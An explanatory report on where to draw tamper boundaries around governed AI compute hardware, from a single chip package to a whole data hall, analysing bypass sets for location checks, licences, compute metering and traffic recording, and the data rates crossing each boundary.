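# Choosing the tamper boundary for governed AI compute: package, board, server, rack or hall

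## What a tamper boundary is and where it can be drawn

A tamper boundary is a physical surface, such as a sealed case or a mesh of fine wires, meant to prevent, detect or respond to unauthorised access to what is inside. Makers of cryptographic hardware have used such surfaces for decades to protect secret keys from thieves. Researchers in AI governance now propose them for governed compute, which is AI hardware whose location or use is subject to rules that someone other than the owner wants to check or enforce. The likely attacker is then the owner, who has physical access to the hardware and plenty of time. The surface could enclose one accelerator (a chip specialised for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit, or GPU) or a building full of them, and its position determines what the attacker has to break.

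### Why anyone would want to check AI chips

Rules on AI can apply to data, algorithms, finished models or the hardware that produces them. Hardware has attracted much of the attention because large training runs need physical sites that draw a great deal of power, governments can withhold advanced chips from a buyer, and arithmetic operations give a rough measure of what a model can do (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The target is also narrow, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure to argue that rules on these chips need hardly affect other computing.

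The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train, and the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023. But developers report their own training figures, and, as Ansari observes, the export rules provide no way to check where a chip went after its sale. This lack of verification matters more between rival states. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of a treaty can depend on whether each member can tell that the others comply. They call the party that claims to comply the prover and the party that checks the claim the verifier.

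Proposals for closing the gap in hardware come down to five functions, most of which O'Gara and colleagues describe in detail:

- **Location checks** use servers in known places, which send a chip a challenge, time its signed reply and estimate from the delay how far away it is.
- **Usage metering** counts clock cycles, arithmetic operations or some other sign of work and reports the total under the chip's signature.
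- **Licences to operate** allow a chip a set amount of work, after which it stops or slows until the owner obtains a new licence.
- **Connection limits** hold accelerators to a fixed group, or cap how many may exchange data, so that an owner cannot quietly assemble a larger training cluster.
- **Workload verification** confirms some property of a computation, for instance that a developer ran a particular safety evaluation, without exposing the model or the code.

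All five depend on components in the owner's possession. In the location check, for example, an owner who can read the private key out of one chip can load it into a second device, leave that device at the approved address to answer challenges, and ship the real chip abroad. The verifier then gets a false answer even though the cryptography works as designed. This is why there is interest in a surface that keeps the owner from reaching the key.

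### From die to hall

AI hardware comes in nested layers, and a designer could in principle draw a tamper boundary around any of them. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is one example. *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) study of hardware-enabled guarantees describes it as it stood in April 2025.

The lowest level is the die, a single piece of silicon. An accelerator die contains small management processors as well as the circuits that do the arithmetic. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 of these processors on each GPU, and one has access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Security functions tend to be on the die, including the root of trust, the component whose keys and first code all later checks rely on.

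The package is the sealed unit that a factory ships as "the chip". Besides the compute dies, it contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that hold the model's weights during a computation, and an interposer, the layer that wires the memory and compute dies together. An attacker has to get into the package to touch that wiring.

The board holds the packages and the power regulators, connectors and firmware storage they need to run. Firmware is the low-level code a device loads when it starts. One GB200 unit has two Blackwell GPUs and a Grace processor, which acts as the host, the general-purpose computer that manages the accelerators. In many other designs the host sits elsewhere in the server, so a boundary around the board encloses more in this system than it usually would.

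A server (which Nvidia here calls a compute tray) holds two of these units, and therefore four accelerators. It also has network cards, two for each pair of GPUs, and a management controller, a small separate computer that operators use to monitor the machine. The controller sits on a plug-in module that technicians can swap. The tray also has eight drive slots, some of which may be empty. Petrie and Aarne see a spare slot as a possible place for verification hardware, but an attacker could also use one.

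The rack holds 72 accelerators in 18 trays. It adds the scale-up network, which consists of nine switches and the very fast NVLink connections that let every GPU exchange data with every other. It also adds liquid cooling, which is necessary because the GPUs are packed so densely. Each can use up to 1,200 watts, so the GPUs alone can give off about 86 kilowatts of heat.

A pod is a set of accelerators meant to work together over such links. In the NVL72, the pod is usually a single rack, but the same layout can spread over two. Google joins its TPU accelerators in a grid with no central switch. A seal around one rack may therefore enclose only part of a pod.

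Finally, the hall is a room, building or shipping container of hardware treated as one enclosed unit. It adds three networks: a slower scale-out network that joins racks over optical cables, a front-end network that leads to storage and the internet, and a management network that serves the controllers. Unlike the smaller units, the hall also contains people.

O'Gara and colleagues estimate that some frontier models rely on more than 100,000 accelerators. The table shows how many separate surfaces a verifier would have to account for at that scale if all the hardware followed the NVL72 layout.

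| Level | What it adds | Accelerators inside one unit | Units per 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Memory stacks, interposer | 1 | 100,000 |
| Board | Power regulation, firmware storage, here also the host | 2 | 50,000 |
| Server | Network cards, management controller, drive slots | 4 | 25,000 |
| Rack | Scale-up switches and links, liquid cooling | 72 | about 1,390 |
| Hall | Scale-out network, outside connections, staff | Thousands or more | One or a few |

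### What counts as a tamper boundary

To turn a surface into a tamper boundary, a designer must define where it runs, list what it encloses and what passes through it, and specify what happens when somebody breaks in. An ordinary server chassis keeps out dust and prevents accidental contact, but it is not a tamper boundary because anyone with a screwdriver can open it and close it again without leaving a trace.

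Naming a level does not settle these points, as Petrie and Aarne show with cooling. A surface around a single chip can run between the chip's face and the metal plate that draws off its heat, in which case it must be very thin and conduct heat very well. It can also run outside the plate, in which case coolant or air has to pass through it. People would describe both as chip-level enclosures, but they enclose different parts and have different openings.

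A tamper boundary is easy to confuse with a software trust boundary, which separates code that a system relies on from code that it does not. The usual form of software trust boundary is the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can attest, meaning it can issue a signed statement of its identity and the software it runs. Such an environment can protect a secret from a hostile operating system yet offer little protection against a probe on the circuit board. As of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its version would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

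A tamper boundary has to hold against people who are allowed in the room. Access control at a building only determines who may come in, and it is run by the owner's guards, even though in governed compute the owner is the party who might tamper. It can form part of a hall-level boundary, but only if the verifier can confirm that the guards and cameras work as intended.

A cryptographic boundary is harder to separate because writers use the phrase in two ways. Harack and colleagues mean a set of gateways that encrypt everything leaving a data centre, so that nobody can read a copied file without keys from both the prover and the verifier. They treat it as one form of "digital perimeter", a barrier that no data can cross unnoticed, and say that any such perimeter presumes separate physical controls on staff and equipment. The other use comes from the standards for security hardware, which have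 the most developed account of what a boundary is.

### How the standards declare a boundary

The US federal standard FIPS 140-3 and the closely related international standard ISO/IEC 19790 govern cryptographic modules, the devices that hold keys and carry out encryption. The current edition of ISO/IEC 19790, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), defines the cryptographic boundary as an "explicitly defined perimeter" around all the hardware, software and firmware components of the module. The module is whatever implements the security functions inside that perimeter. These definitions are circular, perhaps deliberately, and the circularity is useful because a component belongs to the module only once the manufacturer has drawn the boundary around it.

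According to a summary of FIPS 140-3 by the security firm atsec (2019), the manufacturer has to specify the boundary, describe every component, and specify all interfaces and all paths by which data enters or leaves. An evaluator can then check whether any given wire is on the list. Most proposals to govern AI chips have no comparable list and would benefit from one.

The line need not follow the edge of a product. Thales TCT, which sells security hardware, lists chips, server cards, whole appliances and software libraries as examples of modules, and notes that a module may or may not be the product a customer buys. A certified security chip could therefore sit on an accelerator board while the accelerator next to it is outside the certificate. A tamper boundary is always a physical surface, but a cryptographic boundary need not be, since a software library can be a module.

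The standards recognise three physical forms for hardware, according to the consultancy Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* summary: the single chip, the multiple-chip module embedded in a larger product, and the standalone multiple-chip module. These correspond fairly well to the package, the board and the server. A rack fits the standalone form only loosely, and a hall fits none of the three. Anyone who wants to certify a boundary at those sizes will have to write new requirements.

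ISO/IEC 19790 also grades modules on four security levels across eleven areas, including physical security. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, from two makers, IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. They think the techniques might carry over to accelerators if engineers can adapt them to the accelerators' shape and heat. That would be a substantial task because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, much of the research on hardware security concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use very little power, and assumes different attackers. ISO/IEC caution that conforming to the standard is not enough to make a module secure.

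### Evidence, resistance and response

A surface can work against tampering in several ways, and the differences decide which attackers it troubles.

- **Tamper evidence** leaves an irreversible physical change that a later inspector can see.
- **Tamper resistance** raises the cost of getting in beyond what some attackers can pay.
- **Tamper response** acts on a detected intrusion, for example by erasing keys or disabling the chip.

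Tamper response requires sensors to detect tampering, and those sensors need power even when someone has unplugged the machine. Tamper evidence needs neither sensors nor power, but an inspector has to check the device. "Tamper-proof" is a marketing term. According to the encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence*, the engineers who build such devices tend to regard it as an aspiration.

Thales' *Tamper Events* manual describes how a commercial hardware security module responds to tampering. Opening the chassis halts the device and deactivates the storage areas in use. If the customer has enabled a stricter policy, the same event decommissions the module. The customer chooses the policy because the module protects the customer's secrets. In governed compute, someone other than the owner would have to choose, since an owner intent on cheating would pick the mildest setting.

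### Three attackers and the results they want

O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from earlier work that ranks settings from minimally to covertly to openly adversarial, based on how much attackers will spend and how much they mind being discovered. When choosing a boundary, it also helps to consider what each attacker hopes to obtain.

A smuggler wants accelerators that start, run at close to full speed and keep running in a place where the rules forbid them. False reports are useful only until the chips cross the border, and a broken seal does not matter if no inspector will ever see it. Smugglers can also manage careful disassembly. O'Gara and colleagues cite press reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. Against smuggling, tamper evidence adds little to a simple count of missing chips. A surface that disables the hardware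 when breached, or hardware that runs only at its original site, is much more effective.

A covert attacker cheats only where the risk of exposure is low. An owner who cheats this way has to open the tamper boundary, make the change and restore everything well enough to pass inspection of the seals, signatures and inventory. Petrie and Aarne expect a company doing this to tell only a few employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and to limit visible tampering to a handful of devices that it could plausibly report as lost. They cite Volkswagen as a precedent, where dozens of employees took part in modifying cars to pass emissions tests. A state that covertly cheats on a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists. It might also have helped design the enclosure and left a weakness in it to use later.

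A state that openly breaks its agreement wants to remove the restrictions from its whole fleet quickly. It can assign thousands of experts to the task and ruin as many units as it needs to develop a method, provided the method then works on the rest. Evidence of tampering is useless against it, because it has already announced the breach. Only a response that destroys or permanently disables the accelerators before the attackers reach the controls would enforce the restrictions against such a state. Petrie and Aarne concede that nation-states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available. The important figure for a fleet this size is the cost per device, which they find difficult to estimate.

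Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper-evident assurance, as in international nuclear inspections, rather than absolute tamper-proofing, which designers cannot achieve. That seems right for covert attackers, but it assumes that inspectors keep their access and that attackers still have something to lose if they are caught. Those assumptions fail for smugglers, who move hardware out of inspectors' reach, and for openly defiant states, which don't care what inspectors find. A boundary for licences or export controls therefore needs more than one for checking a treaty that both sides still want to keep.

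### What to ask of every boundary

For a given function and attacker, we can compare a tamper boundary the size of a chip with one the size of a building by asking three questions.

*What must be inside the boundary?* Every governance function depends on certain components. A bypass set is a small group of these components that an attacker can control to defeat the function. For a location check, the signing key matters most, while a connection limit also depends on whatever carries or authorises the links. If an attacker can defeat the function using only components outside the tamper boundary, the boundary's strength is irrelevant.

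Electricity, heat, training data, results, firmware updates and the signed statements the verifier relies on must all cross the tamper boundary. Each opening for them gives an attacker an alternative to breaking through the boundary. The boundary's position also determines which links need encryption, because a boundary around the chip leaves the cables between chips exposed, while one around the rack encloses many of them.

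The size of the enclosure affects how easily people can monitor its surface and service the hardware inside. Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody opens after it is sealed, but accelerators fail and have to be replaced. The more hardware an enclosure contains, the more likely something inside will need repair, and every repair gives a technician a legitimate reason to break the seal. Smaller enclosures reduce that problem but leave inspectors with up to 100,000 seals to check.

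## Which components an attacker must control

An owner rarely needs to control all the hardware to defeat a governance function. A copy of one private key can be enough to fake a location check, whereas hiding a transfer between two accelerators may require falsifying records at both ends. A tamper boundary therefore has to enclose the right components, which may be only a few of those present. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with sabotage, and their method applies well here.

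### Bypass sets and the test for a boundary

A bypass set is any group of components that an attacker can control to defeat a governance function. An attacker controls a component by reading its secrets, changing its behaviour or replacing it. Adding components to a bypass set always gives another bypass set, so we need to consider only the minimal ones, where the attacker needs every component to defeat the function.

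Suppose an attacker can control everything outside a boundary and nothing inside it. The attack works if and only if some minimal bypass set lies entirely outside. So a boundary suffices against physical attack if it protects at least one member of every minimal bypass set, even if it doesn't contain everything the function uses.

If a chip checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, an attacker gains nothing by replacing the stored firmware alone, because the chip rejects code without a valid signature. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who can also disturb the chip's power supply may cause the check to pass wrongly, unless the chip has defences against this. The firmware store and the power supply then form a minimal bypass set, so a boundary that protects either of them stops the attack.

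Petrie and Aarne suggest that three processors from different manufacturers could run the same check and settle disagreements by majority. Any two of them then form a minimal bypass set, so the boundary must protect at least two of the three. In general, if any *k* out of *n* components can approve something, the boundary must protect at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them. The same rule applies to the keys that authorise firmware updates. If an update needs three signatures out of five, the designer must keep at least three keys safe.

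*Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees* (Varnado and Whitehead, 2008) describes the nuclear version of this test. Analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a release of radiation, and replace each event with the places where a saboteur could cause it. Solving the tree gives the smallest combinations of areas that a saboteur would have to enter to cause a release, and the plant must protect at least one area in each combination. Early US guidance treated essentially all safety-related equipment as vital, which meant protecting far more. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends the same test in its 2024 guidance.

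Some nuclear practice is also useful for AI hardware. Varnado and Whitehead advise dividing a plant into the smallest areas that guards could feasibly protect, because analysts can merge areas later without collecting new data, but splitting them takes more work. This is a reason to list individual components before choosing between a package, a board and a rack. They also don't assume that a saboteur will be unable to tell which cables matter. There is at least as much reason not to assume this of an accelerator's owner, who can study the board for months.

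They also require an analysis of every operating state, since different equipment matters during refuelling than at full power. Likewise, an accelerator in a crate has different weaknesses from one in a rack. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that a location check based on timed replies cannot run while chips are being shipped or stored, however well a boundary protects the key.

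Passing the test means only that an attacker has to break the boundary, which may still be easy. The result is also reliable only if the list of components is complete. Reactor analysts can start from detailed safety studies, but accelerator designs are mostly proprietary, so an outside verifier could easily miss a debugging connection or a spare data link.

### Where the parts of a governance function sit

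Most governance functions need some version of the same seven parts:

- logic that decides whether a rule has been met;
- keys that sign statements or verify them;
- a sensor or counter that measures something;
- a clock;
- a store for firmware;
- a path that carries the data;
- a switch that disables the hardware or reports on it.

In current Nvidia systems, the keys and the first security logic are on the accelerator die. Nvidia says it fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU at manufacture and never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a dedicated security processor on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs starts from unchangeable memory as soon as the GPU has power and authenticates the next piece of firmware before letting it run.

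That firmware comes from outside the chip, and the host's driver gives the security processor its location in system memory along with its signature. The firmware store can therefore stay outside the boundary as long as the signature check works. But an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the chip also needs rollback protection, a record in secure memory of the lowest version it may accept. That record has to be inside the boundary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that H100s appear to have rollback protection but that it is probably not secure enough, so new chips could be necessary.

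According to the kernel documentation, a persistent store called InfoROM holds the settings a GPU applies at its next start, including its confidential computing mode and NVLink configuration. A governance function that relied on these settings would also need InfoROM inside the boundary, or some way to detect changes to it.

The chain of checks may also begin outside the package. According to an answer in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, the H100's chain runs from an external root-of-trust chip, where the board has one, to the processors on the die. Nvidia's release notes for the GB300 NVL72 list separate firmware for an external root of trust, management controllers, the system BIOS and programmable logic. Nvidia's update guide for the GB200 adds network cards, switch trays and power shelves. Each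 of these components belongs to a bypass set if the function relies on what it does, not merely because it has firmware.

Counters are also on the die, and the H100 can already count floating-point operations, memory accesses and link traffic. But Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner, because firmware interfaces can reach them and they were designed for debugging. A processor-cycle counter can sit on the die, but a clock that keeps time while the machine is unplugged needs its own power, usually from a battery on the board.

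Data takes several routes, and a component on one route may not detect traffic on the others. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory inside the package, up to 900 gigabytes a second with other accelerators over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the general-purpose connection that leads to the host and the wider network. The final part, the switch, can be logic on the die that stops the chip from working or a regulator on the board that cuts the power. An owner can replace a regulator much more easily than part of a die.

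Some functions also depend on the host processor. Nvidia's confidential computing, which encrypts data and isolates it from the machine's operator, requires an Intel or AMD processor with matching protections, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) also finds that the GPU's part cannot operate independently. If the governance logic runs in a protected virtual machine on the host, an attacker who controls only the host processor can bypass it, and a tamper boundary around the accelerator package does not prevent this.

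### The Guarantee Processor and where to put it

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would gather most of these parts in one place. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed enclosing each accelerator with all its memory and a separate secure processor. Everything entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could inspect, block or encrypt it. Tampering with the enclosure would wipe the secrets and permanently disable the accelerator.

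Petrie and Aarne's 2025 report calls this component the Guarantee Processor and leaves its location open. They would like it to be powerful enough to double-check one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell GPU, or about half a per cent of the chip's work. It also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and a design simple enough for outsiders to audit. They consider four existing components that could take on the role:

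- **Processors on the accelerator die** have direct access to the chip's state, and an attacker would struggle to alter signals that never leave the silicon. But the designs are generally proprietary, which makes them hard for a rival state to trust, and only the manufacturer can sign new firmware for them.
- **High-bandwidth memory** is part of every leading accelerator. A processor there could take snapshots of the workload and recompute a sample of results. Current memory stacks have little or no programmable computing ability, although the main manufacturers are trying to add it.
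- **The network card** handles traffic between an accelerator and the scale-out network, and can also read the accelerator's memory. Operators can fit cards from another manufacturer, as Amazon does in its NVL72 systems, so a third party could supply one. But data that moves between accelerators over NVLink does not pass through it.
- **The management module** already monitors the server's power use. Because the accelerator's performance hardly depends on it, engineers could replace it with a governance version with little disruption. It is off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

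Petrie and Aarne regard the network card as the most promising choice for an outside developer, based more on access and speed of deployment than on physical security, for which the die is better.

A lone Guarantee Processor is usually a bypass set by itself, wherever it is placed. Ansari calls it a single point of failure and contrasts it with a design that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the die. The processor's location therefore sets the boundary's minimum size. A processor on the die or in the memory stack can fit inside a sealed package. One on a network card or management module needs a boundary around at least the server, unless the designer puts it in its own sealed case and protects its connection to the accelerator.

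### Four functions put through the test

The table applies the test to four functions, assuming a current Nvidia-style layout with new governance features added. Semicolons separate the minimal bypass sets, most of which have only one member.

| Function | Minimal bypass sets | Smallest boundary that passes | What a boundary around the hardware cannot cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by timed replies | Signing key; logic that controls signing | Package | Network routes; the verifier's own servers |
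| Operating licence held on the chip | Checking logic; stored copy of the issuer's public key; usage counter or clock; record of past licences; switch that stops the chip | Package with an on-die cycle counter; board with a battery-backed clock | Theft of the issuer's private keys |
| Metering of computation on one chip | Counter; stored total; reporting logic; signing key | Package | Work on undeclared hardware |
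| Recording of network traffic | Recorders at both ends, for a transfer between two governed units; recorder at one end, for a transfer to other hardware; any link without a recorder | Package if every link out of it has a recorder inside; otherwise the rack, with recorders on the network cards | Traffic disguised as a permitted workload |

The package entries apply only if the chip withstands disturbances in its power supply. Otherwise, the boundary must include the power regulators, which usually means extending it to the board.

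**Location checks** are the closest of the four to deployment. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly for Blackwell chips first. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay in the chip's reply puts an upper limit on its distance from the verifier's server (the "landmark"). Adding delay cannot make a distant chip look closer, but it can confuse a verifier who treats each delay as an exact distance and triangulates from several.

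A faster route is more useful to the attacker. Verifiers have to allow for the slowest honest reply, and an attacker with a better connection can use that allowance to hide extra distance. Light travels roughly 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of allowance can hide about 100 kilometres once the return trip is counted. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes reducing the allowance by running the check over a low-delay mobile service. In simulation, this cut the variation in delay to 2.6 milliseconds, and the verifier could reject every reply that came through a 300-kilometre relay. Stronger packaging would not solve this problem, or help if an attacker gained control of a landmark server, which the verifier has to protect separately.

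**Licences** have the most single-member bypass sets. An owner who can set back the clock, erase the record of past licences or force the switch open can keep the chip running without controlling any other part. The channel that delivers a licence is not on the list, because the chip checks the licence's signature on arrival. Petrie and Aarne note that licences could reach machines with no internet connection.

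A cycle counter allows a smaller boundary than a clock does, but it limits how much work the chip does between licences, not how much time passes between them. An owner could leave the chip idle and use the saved allowance after the verifier has refused to renew the licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a partial remedy. If a rule must stop chips by a certain date, a real clock is probably worth the larger boundary.

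**Metering** one chip is simple, but metering a model is much harder because a threshold such as the EU's 10^25 operations covers all the computation that contributed to the model, which may include work on thousands of accelerators. In a scheme that Petrie and Aarne sketch, each accelerator sends its data with a log that lists the operations performed by each contributing accelerator separately, to prevent double counting. If one accelerator performs 2,000 operations, sends the result to another that performs 1,000 more, and gets the data back, the true total is 3,000, but adding their running totals of 2,000 and 3,000 would give 5,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes.

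This scheme needs a trusted component, called an interlock, on every path into every accelerator. A single unmonitored path is a bypass set. A package can still pass the test, but only if all its connections go through the interlock.

An independent measurement can add a component to each set an attacker must control. Suppose a verifier compares the chip's signed count with readings from a separate power meter that has its own key. An owner who wants to hide a large training run has to falsify both, so protecting either one is enough. The benefit is limited because power readings are coarse, and an attacker who controls only the counter could still under-report by small amounts without being caught. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study gives their rate of false alarms.

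**Traffic recording** needs a wider boundary because it has to cover every route data can take. In an NVL72, a recorder on the network card misses the NVLink traffic that leaves the server for the rack's switches. Sealing each server would leave that route open, but sealing the rack would enclose both ends of it. The designer would also have to put recorders on the front-end and management networks or block bulk data on them. If the scale-up network spans two racks, the boundary has to include both.

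### False inputs to a working component

An intact component can still produce a false result if an attacker controls its inputs. For example, a chip could find its location from satellite signals and shut down in a forbidden country, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers can spoof GPS. The signal comes from outside any boundary the designer might draw, so it forms a bypass set that no enclosure can protect. Authenticated satellite services such as Galileo's may help, because the receiver can check where the signal came from. The *5G CATS* proposal must address the same weakness, because an attacker with a radio could imitate the mobile operator's cell.

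An owner could also get around a working counter by controlling the training data. They could stop a training run just below a limit, then bring its results into a "new" run as if they were ordinary data. Each run's count would be accurate, but the total for the final model would be too low. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect incoming data, or that the hardware accept large amounts only after a delay. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, they estimate that reaching 10^27 operations this way would take at least 30 months. The delay might make evasion too slow to be worthwhile, though it would still be possible.

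The same problem affects measuring devices away from the main data path. A management module that reads an accelerator's memory over PCIe receives the data through several other components. An attacker who controls one of them may be able to send the module data from an innocent workload while the accelerator runs something else. Sealing the module does not prevent this, because the false data arrives through its ordinary connection. Either the tamper boundary must contain the whole route from the memory to the module, or the readings need cryptographic protection at their source.

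A device on the main path is harder to fool because the accelerator depends on the same data. If an attacker substitutes false inputs before they reach the device, the accelerator computes with them too. This holds only if data cannot reach the accelerator by another route, so designers have to count the accelerator's links before relying on the device's position.

### A genuine key that answers for another machine

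A valid signature shows that a particular key was used, but not which machine did the work. An owner who controls the connection between a verifier and a machine could have a genuine chip elsewhere answer for that machine, with a correct signature and without the key ever leaving its package.

This matters for inspections. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment in which prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of the missing equipment. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking serial numbers first and then sending a powered-on chip a cryptographic challenge to verify its identity, which should expose a non-working replica. To rule out a working replica that forwards the challenge, inspectors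 would also need a tight time limit or a direct connection under their own control.

The verifier needs a firm link between the key and the machine that the statement describes. When the key is on the same die as the computing circuits, the link is inside the package. A key in a separate security chip is easier to detach from the equipment it identifies. Nvidia stores the signing key for its network switch trays in such a chip, a trusted platform module. An attacker who could move the module to another tray and keep it working would have a bypass set without reading the key. The boundary must therefore enclose both the module and the hardware it signs for.

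Even a perfect link covers only the machine that has the key. A metered accelerator can accurately report that it has been idle while its owner trains a model on undeclared chips. Verifiers have to find those chips by other means, such as sales records, power use or inspections.

### Flaws that need no physical access

Some attacks require no physical control of any component on site. A programming error in the governance firmware might let an ordinary user switch off a limit, and a thief could copy an update key from the manufacturer's offices. Every boundary, from the package to the hall, fails the test for these attacks, because the attacker doesn't need physical control of anything the boundary protects.

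Petrie and Aarne list several threats that a tamper boundary does not address: flaws in firmware, rules that misclassify a workload, backdoors from the design stage, and theft of the keys that authorise devices. A boundary does address others on their list, such as physical changes to a counter or a hidden bridge between two clusters. Firmware flaws are especially serious for a large fleet because an attacker may be able to use one flaw on every device that runs the same version, whereas physical tampering has to succeed on each device.

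Nuclear analysts also account for acts that a physical boundary cannot prevent. Varnado and Whitehead assume that any harmful act a saboteur can carry out from off-site has already happened, and then ask what else the saboteur would need. The IAEA analyzes attacks without intrusion separately. A designer of governed compute could likewise assume that the accelerator's firmware has a flaw and check whether a separate Guarantee Processor would still stop the attack. That processor would add little protection if it ran the same flawed code.

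The main remedy for a flaw is a firmware update, and licences can help enforce it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence specify the oldest firmware version the chip may run, so an owner who ignores a repair eventually loses the use of the hardware. A three-month licence could still leave the flaw open for three months. Enforcing updates can also conflict with protecting the owner. Designers could guarantee that chips may always return to a basic version that nobody can revoke, to prevent a regulator from imposing ever stricter rules. If researchers later find a flaw in that version, nobody can close it without the owner's cooperation.

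## What data crosses each boundary and how it can be guarded

A boundary that encloses the right components still has to let data in and out, and every link that crosses it needs its own protection. How hard a link is to protect depends mostly on its speed.

### How much traffic leaves each boundary

The H100 and its links are now two generations old. Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, again joins 72 accelerators. Nvidia's product page lists, for each accelerator, 19.2 terabytes a second to memory, 3 over NVLink and 0.45 over the network. Each pair of accelerators also shares a link of 1.8 terabytes a second to its host processor. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet gave slightly different preliminary figures, including 22 terabytes a second for memory and 3.6 for NVLink.

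The table shows how much data these links could carry across each boundary at most, in terabytes per second. The four middle columns give rates per accelerator.

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Memory | NVLink | Host link | Network | Total per accelerator | Total for the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die, for comparison | 1 | 19.2 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 23.55 | 23.55 |
| Package | 1 | inside | 3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 4.35 | 4.35 |
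| Board | 2 | inside | 3 | inside | 0.45 | 3.45 | 6.9 |
| Server | 4 | inside | 3 | inside | 0.45 | 3.45 | 13.8 |
| Rack | 72 | inside | inside | inside | 0.45 | 0.45 | 32.4 |
| Hall | 100,000 | inside | inside | inside | uplink only | 0.0000004 | 0.04 |

The die and package totals assume that network data has its own route into the package. If it shares the host link, both totals are 0.45 lower. Memory traffic stays inside the package because each Rubin package contains eight stacks of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*.

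The hall's figure is an estimate of actual traffic, not the capacity of a link. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes 100,000 H100-generation accelerators answering users' requests. Each produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, and each token leaves the hall as about 200 bytes of formatted data, for a total of 40 gigabytes a second. The paper assumes wasteful formatting to get an upper bound. Rubin accelerators produce more tokens, but the hall's traffic per accelerator would have to grow about a millionfold to match the rack's.

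A larger boundary usually leaves less traffic per chip to guard because the parts that exchange the most data sit closest together. Moving the boundary from the die to the package cuts that traffic fivefold, and moving it from the server to the rack cuts it almost eightfold.

However, moving the boundary from the board to the server does not reduce the data crossing it, because NVLink runs at full speed from each accelerator to switches elsewhere in the rack. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives 14.4 terabytes a second for a tray of four, exactly four times the older figure for one accelerator. Nvidia also sells an eight-accelerator server, the HGX Rubin NVL8, with the NVLink switches inside. Only its network traffic leaves the chassis, at 0.2 terabytes a second per accelerator, so a server boundary there encloses the NVLink traffic as a rack boundary would in the other design.

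The hall's advantage depends on how the owner uses the hall. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split training between distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. The uplink would then carry updates to the model as well as answers to users, and its traffic could be far higher than the table shows.

### Encrypting, recording or capping a link

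**Encryption and authentication** usually go together. Encryption makes data unreadable without a key, and authentication adds a short tag, computed with a key, that lets the receiver detect any change. A valid tag shows that someone with the key sent the data and that nobody altered it on the way, but not what the data is or how the sender produced it.

Encrypting the links is enough to enforce a connection limit. If governance hardware gives keys only to an approved group of accelerators, other machines cannot read the data even if the owner runs extra cables to them. But the approved group could still be used to train a forbidden model, and anyone watching a link can see how much data passes and when.

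Encryption is awkward when some data must leave the boundary in readable form. Under Harack and colleagues' two-key scheme, a finished model could stay encrypted until the verifier has checked it, which gives the prover a strong reason to cooperate. But the hardware would have to distinguish model weights from answers to users, even if the work is spread over many chips.

**Recording commitments** leaves the data readable but makes it hard to lie about later. A device on the link computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and sends it to the verifier while the prover keeps the original. If the verifier later asks about that hash, the prover must produce matching data. A match proves that this data crossed the link. The verifier has to repeat the declared computation in a facility that both sides trust to check whether the data came from it.

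The verifier can check a random sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false reporting in 0.1% of records, however much traffic there is.

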